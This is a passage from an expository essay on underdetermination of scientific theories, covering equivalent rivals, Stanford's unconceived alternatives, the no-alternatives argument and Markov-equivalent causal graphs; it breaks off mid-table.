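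One of two equivalent hypotheses may gain support from elsewhere, for instance because it follows from a more general theory that has succeeded in other areas. Suppose that, according to one account, the Moon's gravity raises the tides, while according to a rival, the Moon has no such influence and an undetectable agent pulls on the sea exactly as the Moon's gravity would. Both accounts predict the same tides at every harbour. But the first follows from Newton's general theory of gravitation, which was supported by the discovery of Neptune. That discovery therefore also supports the first account, although neither account implies anything about planets.

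The obvious objection is that the rival can be extended so that undetectable agents produce the effects of gravity everywhere, including at Neptune. The discovery of Neptune then fits both accounts equally well, and the first loses its outside support. If the rivals are complete systems of the world, nothing lies outside them that could support either one. Laudan and Leplin's point is therefore strong against rivals to a single hypothesis but much weaker against rivals to a complete system.

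Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, makes an objection that also applies to large rivals. He thinks the premise of equal support looks plausible only on a crude account of evidence, in which an observation equally supports every theory that implies it. On that account, Newton's theory plus the claim that cats can read minds would be as well supported as Newton's theory alone, and nobody reasons like this. Norton's example of a large rival is a geology in which the Earth came into existence in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils. Geologists have detailed evidence for the dates of particular geological eras. Nothing in the rocks favors 4004 BC over 8008 BC or last Tuesday, so it is odd to claim that they support that date as strongly as they support ordinary geology.

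Norton surveys other accounts of evidence and finds that most of them do not imply that equivalent theories get equal support. Some add a requirement like Mayo's, that the observation would probably not have occurred if the hypothesis were false. Norton thinks that a test that meets this requirement, as a randomised trial can, automatically excludes the rivals. This does not quite answer Kukla, whose rivals are ways the hypothesis could be false and the observation still occur. The requirement excludes them only if they are improbable to begin with.

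The Bayesian account makes it clear how much depends on this. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E, Bayes' theorem implies that

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)].

If the theories make the same predictions, the fraction in the middle is 1, and the evidence does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose T₁ starts with a probability of 0.09, T₂ with 0.01, and all other theories together with 0.9. Both T₁ and T₂ imply E, which has a probability of only 0.1 if one of the other theories is true. Observing E raises T₁ to about 0.47 and T₂ to about 0.05. Both are about five times as probable as before, but T₁ is still nine times as probable as T₂.

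Equivalent theories therefore need not be equally believable, and Kukla's second premise is false as stated. But observation did not make T₁ more believable than T₂, and observations that both predict equally well will not change how much more believable it is. A defender of the argument can ask what justified considering T₁ more believable from the start, since the predictions can't. A weaker version of the premise still holds, namely that evidence alone does not favor either of two complete rivals.

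### One theory in two wordings

Two theories that make the same predictions may also be the same theory in different words. For example, nobody has to choose whether to believe a biochemistry textbook or its German translation. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, discuss when a scientist can treat two theories that seem to disagree as the same theory.

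Quine imagined a physics book with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped throughout. The new book seems to contradict the old one, but it states the same theory. Quine proposed that two formulations express one theory if they are empirically equivalent and reinterpreting the terms of one makes it identical to the other. Magnus, in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, thinks this rule mishandles important cases. De Haro's 2021 paper adds that two theories with matching formulas are the same only if they also describe the same things in the world.

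Physicists have sometimes decided that two descriptions were equivalent when this was far from obvious. In the physics of 1900, a magnet moving past a wire at rest creates an electric field, which drives a current through the wire. If the wire moves past a magnet at rest, there is no electric field, and a different kind of force drives the current. The current is the same in both cases. An orthodox physicist of the time would have thought that one description was correct, even if nobody could find out which. Einstein concluded in 1905 that they describe the same situation, because only the relative motion of the magnet and the wire is real.

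Norton thinks something similar may be true of every convincing example of equivalence. To show that two theories are equivalent, philosophers need a proof short enough for a journal article. A theory has far too many observable consequences to list, and the only manageable way to describe them all is through the theory's own structure, such as its fields and forces. A short proof must therefore connect the structure of one theory to the structure of the other. If each theory converts completely into the other, they are probably one theory in two wordings. If one has structure left over, the extra structure isn't needed for the predictions and probably represents nothing real. Norton calls the display of such examples "self-defeating" because the easier it is to prove that two theories are equivalent, the weaker the case that there are two.

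Norton claims only that we can't rule out that the theories are the same, and Frost-Arnold and Magnus show why it would be risky to claim more. Their example compares ordinary particle physics with particle physics plus an undetectable dragon in a garage. If somebody built a dragon detector a century from now and it went off, the two theories would turn out to have been different all along, even though the dragon now seems to be mere words. Norton and his opponents can agree that truly equivalent theories are the same theory. Norton starts from the equivalence and infers that the theories are the same, whereas Laudan and Leplin start from the difference and infer that they are not truly equivalent.

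Frost-Arnold and Magnus think that neither inference is safe as a general policy, and they suggest two reasons for treating the theories as rivals. The first is that scientists can reasonably expect to detect the disputed item one day. Before there were neutrino detectors, it would have been rash to call neutrinos a figure of speech. The second is that the disputed item helps scientists develop the theory, as absolute velocity helped Newton but no longer helped physicists in 1905. Whether either reason applies depends on what people know at the time, so whether two theories are "really" one is partly a scientific judgement that may turn out to be wrong.

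### Gravity as a force and as curvature

Newtonian gravity is a good test of these ideas. In Newton's theory, a falling apple accelerates because a force pulls on it. If φ is the gravitational potential, then

acceleration = −(slope of φ).

In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs showed how to produce the same motions without a force. Move the slope to the other side,

acceleration + slope of φ = 0,

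and treat the whole left-hand side as a measure of how far a path departs from being straight in a curved spacetime. The apple now follows the straightest path available, and nothing pulls on it. This is possible because gravity accelerates all bodies equally, so one curvature works for apples and planets alike.

Earman counted Newton's theory of gravity and Cartan's version of it as two serious theories with the same predictions. Norton counts them as two wordings of one theory, and the ease of getting from one to the other by moving a term across an equals sign supports his view. But Pitts thinks the difference matters more than Norton allows. Cartan's version permits every universe that Newton's does and some others, so in principle an observation could fit Cartan's theory and refute Newton's.

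Pitts also describes how the wording of a theory affects what physicists think of next. Someone who treats gravity as a field in flat spacetime will readily ask whether it might have a finite range, as Carl Neumann and Hugo von Seeliger did in the 1890s. The question hardly comes up for someone who treats gravity as geometry, because finite-range theories can't be expressed entirely as curvature. By Frost-Arnold and Magnus's standard of usefulness, this is a reason not to merge the two versions.

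General relativity has similar rivals. Wolf and colleagues describe two theories in which spacetime lacks the curvature it has in Einstein's theory, and other geometrical properties produce the effects of gravity. Their equations of motion match Einstein's, so no test within classical physics could distinguish the three. Their predictions might differ once physicists combine them with quantum theory, the kind of change in auxiliary assumptions that Laudan and Leplin had in mind. For now, the famous tests of general relativity provide no specific evidence that gravity is curvature.

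### Spacetimes that no observer could tell apart

An observer can see only events whose light has had time to reach her. If space expands fast enough, light from some regions will never reach her, even if she lives forever. Clark Glymour and David Malament used this in 1977 to describe pairs of spacetimes that differ in overall shape, although no observer inside them could find out which one she lives in, because everything she could ever see in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

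In 2009 John Manchak showed that the underdetermination persists even if she assumes that the laws of physics in her neighbourhood hold everywhere.

Norton's argument about wordings does not fit this case well, because two universes with different shapes are different universes, not one universe described in two ways. The case also differs from the evil spirit, since the observer's ignorance is due to an ordinary physical fact about light. This is probably the clearest example of permanent underdetermination in physics. But both spacetimes obey general relativity, so the observer has no reason to doubt her theory of gravity. She can't know the shape of the whole universe, but most of her beliefs about the universe don't depend on it.

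### A mass too small to measure

Pitts instead considers rival theories whose predictions can be as close as one likes but are not exactly the same. Because the predictions differ, nobody can dismiss the rivals as one theory in two wordings.

In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the photon, the particle of light, has no mass. In a family of theories named after Alexandre Proca, it has a small mass m. Light then travels slightly slower than the constant that physicists call "the speed of light", and the electric potential of a charge falls off with distance r in proportion to

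(1/r) · e^(−mr)

instead of 1/r (in units that suit the formula). As m approaches zero, all the predictions of Proca's theory approach Maxwell's. Experiments have shown that the mass is below about 10⁻⁵⁰ grams, and better experiments may lower the limit. But every measurement has some margin of error, so there will always be masses small enough to fit the results as well as zero does.

This underdetermination is "permanent" only if Maxwell is right or the photon's mass is too small to detect. If the photon has a measurable mass, physicists may one day detect it and refute Maxwell. An experiment could also refute any particular Proca theory that gives the photon a mass large enough to measure, but no experiment could show that the mass is exactly zero.

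Pitts gives two reasons to care about a photon mass of less than 10⁻⁵⁰ grams. First, the tiny difference in predictions goes with a large difference in the theories. For instance, electric charge must be conserved under Maxwell's equations but need not be under Proca's. Second, physicists have been wrong about such small masses before. They long assumed that neutrinos have no mass, but now believe they have a small one.

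Whether ever stricter limits make a photon mass ever less probable depends on a Bayesian's priors, as Pitts shows. In an invented example, a mass of exactly zero has a probability of 0.5, and the other 0.5 is spread over masses up to 10⁻⁴⁶ grams. Experiments then lower the limit to 10⁻⁵⁰ grams. If the second 0.5 was spread evenly, only a ten-thousandth of it remains, and the probability that the photon has a mass drops to about 0.0001. If instead each power of ten between 10⁻⁶⁶ and 10⁻⁴⁶ got an equal share, sixteen of the twenty shares remain, and the probability drops only to 0.44.

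With unlimited time and precision, the experimental limit on the photon's mass would eventually outweigh either prior. But some physicists estimate, from the age of the universe and the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, that nobody could measure a mass below roughly 10⁻⁶⁶ grams. If so, the choice of prior may always matter. Hardly any physicist would now put the probability that photons have mass near one half, but Pitts doubts that the evidence alone can determine the right figure.

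He does not conclude that every theory has such a rival. The same method fails for the theories of the weak and strong nuclear forces. Without quantum mechanics, a version with a small added mass approximates the massless version as closely as one likes, but once physicists include quantum mechanics, some predictions differ by a fixed amount however small the mass is. This change in background theory destroyed an equivalence, as Laudan and Leplin said could happen. A future theory could do the same for the photon, since certain ways of unifying the forces would rule out a photon mass of Proca's kind. Physicists therefore have to calculate case by case whether a theory has a close rival that experiments can't exclude.

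### Dark energy and cosmic inflation

Wolf and Read (2025) argue in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* that cosmology is now in the position Pitts described. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, and it accounts for about 70% of the universe's energy. It may be a constant of nature. The simplest alternative is a field that fills space and changes slowly. The field's energy depends on its value φ through a function V(φ), and different choices of V correspond to different physical processes.

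What astronomers can measure is mainly how the expansion has changed over time. They summarise the behaviour of dark energy in two numbers, w₀ and wₐ, using the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where w is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density and a is the size of the universe relative to its size today. A constant of nature would have w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Recent results from the DESI survey of galaxies favour values that change over time, with a statistical significance of about four standard deviations. But if that result holds up, it will eliminate only the constant. Many different functions V can come arbitrarily close to the same pair of numbers.

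The reason is that the universe began to accelerate only recently, so the field has not had time to change much. Over such a short stretch, most of the functions that physicists have proposed look alike:

V(φ) ≈ V₀ ± ½m²φ².

They may still differ greatly later on. In one popular model, V eventually becomes negative and the universe collapses. In another, which can match the first as closely as one likes today, the acceleration ends without a collapse.

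Inflation is a burst of very rapid expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the first fraction of a second. It was probably driven by a field, and models of it are compared mainly by two numbers. One is how the strength of the early ripples in density varies with their size, and the other is the strength of gravitational waves from the same period relative to those ripples. Cosmologists once hoped that these numbers would single out a model, but several kinds of model can cover much or all of the range that observations still allow. Some predict gravitational waves far too weak for the next generation of instruments to detect.

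Wolf and Read think the underdetermination is very likely permanent in both cases. Nobody can return to the early universe, and measuring the expansion reveals as little about the physics behind dark energy as measuring a liquid's viscosity does about its molecules. They allow for an unforeseen revolution in what cosmologists can observe, so their claim is a forecast about instruments, and Laudan and Leplin's warning applies to it. The forecast is well supported, though. The other signals astronomers might detect would point to more complicated models, which Wolf and Read expect to be even harder to tell apart.

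Wolf and Read then ask whether anything other than observation could decide among models of inflation. The best hope is that the field behind inflation is the Higgs field, the only fundamental field of the right type that experiments have confirmed. The simplest version fails because it predicts density ripples many orders of magnitude too strong. A version in which the Higgs field interacts directly with the curvature of spacetime fits the data, and it predicts gravitational waves that observations could confirm. If observations confirmed them, Wolf and Read think the hundreds of competing models would lose most of their interest, although they would not be refuted. Another approach is to construct one general theory that contains all the models as special cases. Wolf and Read find this useful for calculation but not a solution, since it leaves open which special case is true and does not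 describe how inflation ended.

Wolf and Read are more hopeful about dark energy. Since the models agree on the short formula for V, cosmologists can believe what the formula describes, a field with a certain energy and mass, and stop arguing about the rest. Stanford gives the Newtonian the same advice, though the dispute over dark energy is still open. Wolf and Read admit that this works only within one family of models. It does not help cosmologists decide between a new field and a change to the law of gravity, a choice for which Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk (2023), in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant*, say underdetermination may be a particular problem. Cosmologists would also give up more than the Newtonian did, because the part of V they would stop arguing about determines whether the universe will one day collapse, whereas nothing else in her physics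 depended on how fast the universe was drifting.

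## Rivals nobody has thought of yet

Cosmologists can at least list the models of inflation that they can't tell apart, but scientists can't list rivals that nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill saw this problem in the nineteenth century. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for all the known phenomena, and that there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are "unfitted to conceive" because we have experienced nothing like them.

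An *unconceived alternative* is a serious rival theory that fits the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of. Stanford thinks such alternatives are a more serious threat than Kukla's constructed rivals. An unconceived alternative need not agree with the current theory about everything, so an experiment may decide between the two once somebody thinks of it. In that case the underdetermination is transient. But if the winner also has an unconceived alternative, and so does its successor, the same problem recurs whenever scientists ask whether to believe their best theory.

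Stanford concedes that today's best theories are much better supported than any rivals scientists have worked out. His reason for thinking that there are others comes from history:

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because it explains the evidence better than the rivals they have considered.
2. This method is reliable only if they have considered all the serious rivals.
3. In the past, scientists in many fields repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that their evidence supported about equally well, and that later scientists accepted.
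4. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every serious rival.
5. Therefore, today's fundamental theories probably have such rivals too, and beating the known ones is not enough to justify believing them.

Mechanics is an example of the third step. The evidence people had for Aristotle's account of motion also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, but in each case nobody had yet thought of the later theory.

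Stanford calls his argument the New Induction. The old one, the *pessimistic induction*, is that many successful theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. A defender of today's theories can reply that they are far more precise and successful than the old ones. This does not answer Stanford, because his argument concerns scientists' ability to think of rival theories rather than the success of the theories they have, and it is harder to claim that today's physicists are more imaginative than Newton.

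### Darwin's gemmules

Stanford's main example is Darwin's theory of heredity, which Stanford also examines in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. In his account, they circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive organs, and in the offspring they direct the growth of new parts.

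Pangenesis explained a great deal. According to the theory, children resemble their parents because gemmules from each part of the parent help form the same part of the child. Traits can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant, and some animals regrow lost limbs because gemmules gather at the wound. A change that a parent acquires during life can reach the offspring because the altered part sheds altered gemmules.

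Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis" in print, but his letters show that he was convinced of it. According to Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, he failed to see that there was a quite different way to explain the same resemblances. Write P for a feature of the parent's body, C for the same feature in the child and S for hereditary material that both of them carry. Darwin's theory and its rival are then:

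- The parent's body shapes the child's: P → C
- Shared material shapes both: P ← S → C

Modern genetics is a theory of the second kind. Darwin was like someone who sees that gaming and aggression go together but never considers that neglect might cause both.

His cousin Francis Galton did think of a common cause. In *A Theory of Heredity* (1876), he gave the name "stirp" to all the hereditary germs in a newly fertilised egg. In his theory, only a few develop into the person's body. The rest stay latent, multiply and help to form the stirps of the next generation, which is why people can pass on ancestral traits they lack themselves. Galton said he had drawn largely on Darwin's own arguments, and that more than one theory could explain many of the facts about inborn traits. Nobody could look at the germs to find out which was right. He compared biologists studying an egg to people looking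 through a post office window at heaps of letters they can't read.

The facts Darwin had collected about inborn traits supported a rival that he had not considered, and Novick and Scholl add that he did not grasp its merits even after Galton proposed it. But the rival did not fit everything that Darwin counted as a fact. He believed reports that guinea pigs could inherit epilepsy caused by an injury to their parents. Pangenesis explains this easily, but a theory that denies any effect of the parent's body on the child's does not. Galton thought that much of the evidence for such inheritance was questionable, and he kept a modified pangenesis in a minor role to explain the rest. The claim that the evidence supported both theories equally well is therefore plausible only if Galton was right to discount these reports.

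Galton had also tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between different breeds of rabbit to see whether the donors' gemmules would affect the offspring. They did not, and he declared the doctrine false "beyond all doubt". Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* reprints Darwin's reply that this was hasty. Darwin had never said that gemmules travel in the blood, so he could blame the result on that auxiliary assumption.

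The German biologist August Weismann, another of Stanford's examples, also held that parent and child share hereditary material. He believed that this material must break up as the embryo grows, with different cells receiving different pieces, because he could think of no other way for cells to become different. Biologists now think that nearly all cells keep all of the material and that different kinds of cells use different parts of it.

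### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen made a similar objection in 1989, without the history. In an *inference to the best explanation*, scientists think of some hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and conclude that the best one is probably true. But the best hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot. The probability that they end up with the truth is

P(the truth is among the hypotheses considered) × P(they choose it, if it is among them).

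If the first probability is 0.3, even scientists who always pick the true hypothesis when it is among those they consider will be right only 30% of the time. Better evidence or a better way of ranking the hypotheses can improve only the second probability.

Adding "or some other theory" makes the list complete but doesn't help with the ranking. "Some other theory" makes no definite predictions, so nobody can judge how well it explains the evidence. Van Fraassen's objection is harmless where people have good reason to think their list is already complete, or nearly so. Novick and Scholl mention Sherlock Holmes, who finds that only one hypothesis fits the facts and concludes that a man was forced to take poison. Holmes was choosing among kinds of death that detectives already knew about, whereas Darwin was proposing a new kind of particle.

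The bad-lot objection shows only that the truth may be missing from the list, but Stanford uses history to argue that it often is. Novick and Scholl accept both points but deny that biologists rely on this kind of inference as much as philosophers suppose. Most of Darwin's colleagues rejected pangenesis, including some who accepted evolution. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that it explained more than any earlier theory, but objected that every element of it was an inference. The botanist Federico Delpino listed four claims about gemmules that nobody had shown to be true, the first being that they exist.

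Lewes and Delpino were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* or "true cause". Before scientists use a cause to explain something, they should show that it exists and can produce effects of the relevant kind, and they need evidence for this beyond the fact that it would explain what they observed. Novick and Scholl argue that twentieth-century geneticists met this standard. When a white-eyed female fruit fly mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red. In 1913 Calvin Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that some eggs get both and others get neither. Under the microscope, the exceptional daughters did have an abnormal set of chromosomes. They had the same parents as the ordinary daughters and differed only in which parent their X chromosomes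 came from, so the difference in eye colour had to come from the chromosomes.

Unconceived alternatives were still possible, but they became more limited. By 1955, chemists could transfer a heritable trait between bacteria with DNA that contained at most 0.02% protein. A sceptic suggested that the trace of protein transmitted the trait and the DNA merely protected it. This was possible, but it was a suggestion about contamination, which biologists knew how to look for. Other causes might also contribute to heredity, and recent work suggests that some do, but that does not refute the claim that DNA can transmit traits.

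This is a good answer for chromosomes and DNA. It limits Stanford's conclusion to theories whose main support is that they explain the evidence. Many theories about the very early universe are of this kind, since nobody can isolate the field behind inflation and see what happens without it.

### Whether the past is a fair guide

Other critics think science has become better at finding rivals. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin, a large and well-connected community may consider possibilities that no single member would. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that the search would have to improve so much that hardly any serious rivals remained undiscovered, and that scientists have never managed this before.

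He also argues that the search has become worse. Gentlemen of independent means could pursue any idea they liked, but today's scientists need grants, which they get by persuading panels of colleagues who mostly accept the current theories. Kuhn thought that revolutionary ideas come mainly from people who are young or new to a field. At the US National Institutes of Health, researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive research awards in 1980 but less than 17% in 2003. In one experiment, reviewers rated invented studies higher when they supported conventional treatments than when they supported unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. Models of scientific communities also suggest that good communication makes them more likely to agree too early on a mistaken view.

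Stanford admits that these changes are hard to weigh against the advantages of size and diversity. His figures show that unorthodox work is hard to fund and publish, but they don't quite show that nobody thinks of it. A biologist can have an idea without a grant, although developing it into a serious rival usually takes time and money. His first reply is therefore more convincing than his claim that things are getting worse.

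Another response is that past theories were partly right. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, argues that a *selective realist*, who believes only certain parts of successful theories, can withstand both the old and the new induction. If later theories keep those parts, an unconceived alternative does not threaten them. Stanford calls such defences "pyrrhic victories" when they rescue old theories by weakening what we may believe about current ones.

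Selective realists also need to identify the right parts in advance. Galton listed four assumptions that he thought almost any theory based on separate hereditary particles had to make. One was that undeveloped germs survive and pass to the next generation, and something like it is part of modern genetics. Biologists have abandoned two others, that every small unit of the body has its own germ and that the body's organisation depends wholly on attractions and repulsions between germs. Galton considered all four about equally secure, so a selective realist in 1876 would have needed a better guide than his judgement to choose among them. The *vera causa* standard is one candidate, because it would have required biologists to wait.

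Critics also question Stanford's choice of examples. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses him of cherry-picking and argues that his cases fit an optimistic reading as well as a pessimistic one. For example, within a decade of Darwin's theory of heredity, somebody had thought of a common cause, and biologists later discovered chromosomes and DNA. Also, three theories of heredity from one century are not independent samples of science. A fair test would draw theories at random from many fields and count how often a serious alternative turned up later. That would require a rule for what counts as a serious alternative, and *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* argues that nobody has supplied a precise one.

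The sample of usable historical cases is also smaller than it looks. Frost-Arnold points out in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* that Stanford can't use cases in which scientists already knew about the theory that later won. The particle theory of light is probably such a case, since Huygens had proposed a wave theory in Newton's lifetime. These cases may be good evidence that successful theories are often false, but not that scientists failed to think of the rival theory.

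Stanford says that history provides fallible evidence, not proof. Samuel Ruhmkorff argues in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that history does not show that any particular field has unconceived alternatives, but that realists still need evidence that there probably aren't any. This seems right, because a bad historical sample weakens the case that today's theories have unconceived alternatives but gives no reason to think they have none.

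### When a long search finds nothing

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, try to say when there is such evidence. If scientists have looked hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, this might suggest that few alternatives exist, which would make the theory more likely to be right. From the 1980s, for example, particle physicists thought that only some version of the Higgs mechanism could account for their data. Long before they found evidence of it at the Large Hadron Collider, they expected to find it there, though they had no great confidence in any particular version.

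Dawid and colleagues treat the argument as a problem in probability. Let T be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F the fact that nobody has found an alternative. Y is the number of alternatives that exist, found or not, and D is the difficulty of finding one, which includes the limits of the scientists' abilities and resources. The variables are connected as follows:

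T ← Y → F ← D

F does not bear on T directly. It is evidence about Y, and Y is relevant to T. The proof uses five assumptions:

- If scientists already knew the number of alternatives, failing to find one would tell them nothing more about T.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Having more alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
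- Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the scientists' theory is right.
- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the chance of failure and the chance that the theory is right both really differ.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so failing to find an alternative confirms the theory. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain that there are.

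An invented example shows how this works. Suppose there is either one alternative or nine, with equal probability. The theory has a probability of 0.5 of being right if there is one and 0.1 if there are nine, so P(T) starts at 0.3. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the probability of finding no alternative is:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| One alternative | 0.6 | 0.9 |
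| Nine alternatives | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Averaged over the two levels of difficulty, the probability of failure is 0.75 with one alternative and 0.45 with nine. Failure therefore raises the probability that there is only one alternative from 0.5 to 0.625, and P(T) rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

But the probability that the problem is hard rises more, from 0.5 to about 0.71. Failure to find an alternative is therefore better evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is right. If the scientists knew that the problem was easy, P(T) would rise to 0.44, but if they knew that it was hard, it would rise only to 0.31. Dawid and colleagues discuss this difficulty and conclude that a significant no-alternatives argument must also show that failure supports the theory more than it supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard, which they say is difficult to show in general. Stanford's examples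 suggest that the problem often is too hard, and that Darwin's failure to think of a common cause was poor evidence that there was none.

The definition of an alternative also limits the result. Dawid and colleagues count theories as the same if they make identical predictions or differ only in the value of a parameter. Without these rules, anyone could easily produce infinitely many alternatives. The argument therefore supports the claim that a theory's predictions are right, but not that its account of unobservable things is true. It also can't help anyone choose between Maxwell's massless photon and one with a tiny mass.

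Some critics have challenged the assumptions. One is that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, which is doubtful because a problem with many solutions might well be easier. Frederik Herzberg's *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem without this assumption. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that something other than a theory's own evidence can confirm it. The objection is partly fair, because anyone who accepts the five assumptions has already agreed that failure to find alternatives is evidence about how many there are, and that this number matters. But both claims are plausible, and many people who accept them may not have noticed what follows from them.

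A more important question is how much the failure to find alternatives confirms a theory. Tushar Menon argues in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the effect is significant only with implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful field of research. This fits a suggestion in the original paper that if similar theories in the same field have repeatedly made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, since otherwise scientists would have been lucky to choose the right ones. Physicists can then use that record to estimate how many alternatives a new theory has.

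The suggestion makes the argument depend on the history of science, as Stanford's does. By 1846, nobody had found a workable alternative to Newton's theory of gravitation in more than 150 years, and the theory had just led astronomers to a new planet. An astronomer who reasoned this way would have become more confident that the theory would agree with all future observations, and Mercury's orbit would have proved her wrong. One such case doesn't refute an argument about probabilities, but it shows that a theory can make correct predictions for a long time even when there is an important alternative that nobody has thought of. Physicists therefore can't use the record alone to estimate how many alternatives there are.

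## Causal stories that fit the same observations

Scientists can count the possible causal graphs for a given set of variables, even though they can't count the theories nobody has thought of. For three variables, there are 25 graphs without loops or hidden common causes, and mathematicians have worked out which of them unlimited observation could tell apart. Mayo-Wilson takes this as a reason to distrust sweeping claims that every theory has an equivalent rival, or that none does. In causal inference, some graphs have equivalent rivals and others don't, and researchers can calculate which do.

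### Three coins

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin X, which shows 0 or 1. A device then sets a second coin Y to match X with probability 0.8, and another device sets a third coin Z to match Y with probability 0.8. The causal graph is X → Y → Z, and the probability that all three coins show 1 is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The other combinations work the same way.

| X, Y, Z | Probability of each combination |
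|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 | 0.32 |
| 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0 | 0.02 |

X and Z match in the top and bottom rows, so they match 2 × (0.32 + 0.02) = 68% of the time.

Now suppose that somebody tosses Z instead, that Y copies Z and that X copies Y, each with probability 0.8. The graph is now Z → Y → X, but the table is the same. The table is also the same if somebody tosses Y and the other two coins copy it (X ← Y → Z). An observer who saw only the final positions could watch a million rounds and estimate every probability very precisely without learning which graph is right. However, forcing X to show 1 and then watching Y would reveal whether X affects Y.

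This does not depend on the convenient numbers. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, point out that the probability of two things together can be split up from either end:

P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

An arrow from Y to X can fit the same data equally well as an arrow from X to Y, using different probabilities. In an invented survey of 200 children, half suffer neglect and half of the neglected children are aggressive, so the share who are both is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we start with aggression instead, 60 of the 200 children are aggressive and 50 of those 60 suffer neglect, which gives 60/200 × 50/60 = 1/4. All the survey's figures would be the same whether neglect caused both gaming and aggression, or heavy gaming led parents to neglect their children and the neglect made the children aggressive.

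The choice between Darwin's and Galton's theories of heredity posed the same problem. Even if biologists had been able to measure the hereditary material, they could not have determined from correlations alone whether it was a link in a causal chain from parent to child, as Darwin thought, or a common cause of both, as Galton thought.

If X and Z each behave like a fair coin but match 68% of the time, observation can rule out the graph X → Y ← Z, in which X and Z separately cause Y. In this graph, neither X nor Z causes the other and they have no common cause, so by the causal Markov condition they are independent and would match only 50% of the time, whatever the probabilities for Y.

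Knowing the value of a common effect can make its independent causes correlate. Suppose that X and Z are separate fair coins and that Y is 1 whenever at least one of them shows 1. In the rounds where Y is 1, the coins are equally likely to show 1 and 1, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, so they match only a third of the time instead of half. They correlate in these rounds because if one coin did not produce the effect, the other must have. In a chain or a common-cause graph, knowing Y instead removes the correlation between X and Z.

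### The Verma–Pearl theorem

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same statistical independences, and all the graphs equivalent to a given graph form its *Markov equivalence class*. Verma and Pearl's theorem states that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have

- the same links, whichever way the arrows point, and
- the same pairs of unlinked causes with a common effect, like X and Z in X → Y ← Z.

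The common effect of two unlinked causes is called a *collider* here for short, though specialists say "unshielded collider".

Links and colliders both affect which variables are independent. Two variables are linked exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent once it is conditioned on. If they are not linked, conditioning on the direct causes of one of them, for instance, will make them independent. When two unlinked variables share a neighbour, they can be independent given a set that includes the neighbour only if the neighbour is not a collider. To prove that no other feature of the graph affects the independencies, Verma and Pearl show that when two graphs have the same links and colliders, every path that carries a correlation in one has a counterpart in the other.

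They also describe how to work backwards from data, assuming faithfulness. For each pair of variables, the researcher looks for a set of other variables that makes the two independent, and draws a line between them if no such set exists. If two unlinked variables share a neighbour, and adding it to the set that made them independent makes them dependent, the researcher draws arrows from both into the neighbour, making it a collider. Finally, the researcher adds an arrow to any remaining line where the opposite direction would create another collider or a loop.

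Suppose a survey finds that neglect and bullying are independent, that both correlate with aggression, and that they correlate with each other among equally aggressive children. Aggression is then a collider, a common effect of neglect and bullying. Suppose also that school suspension is directly linked only to aggression. If suspension caused aggression, suspension and neglect would be independent, because they would be two unlinked causes of the same effect. The survey finds that they correlate, so aggression must cause suspension. Given the assumptions, the researcher has learned the direction of causation from correlations alone.

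Sometimes the independences in the data determine the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. In one of Mayo-Wilson's examples, intelligence and work ethic each affect both test scores and school grades. Every arrow in this graph points into a collider, so no other graph implies the same independences.

### How large the classes are

The theorem sorts the 25 graphs on three variables into 11 classes.

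| Number of links | Graphs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 with a single graph |
| One | 6 | 3 with two graphs each |
| Two | 12 | 3 with three graphs each, 3 with a single graph |
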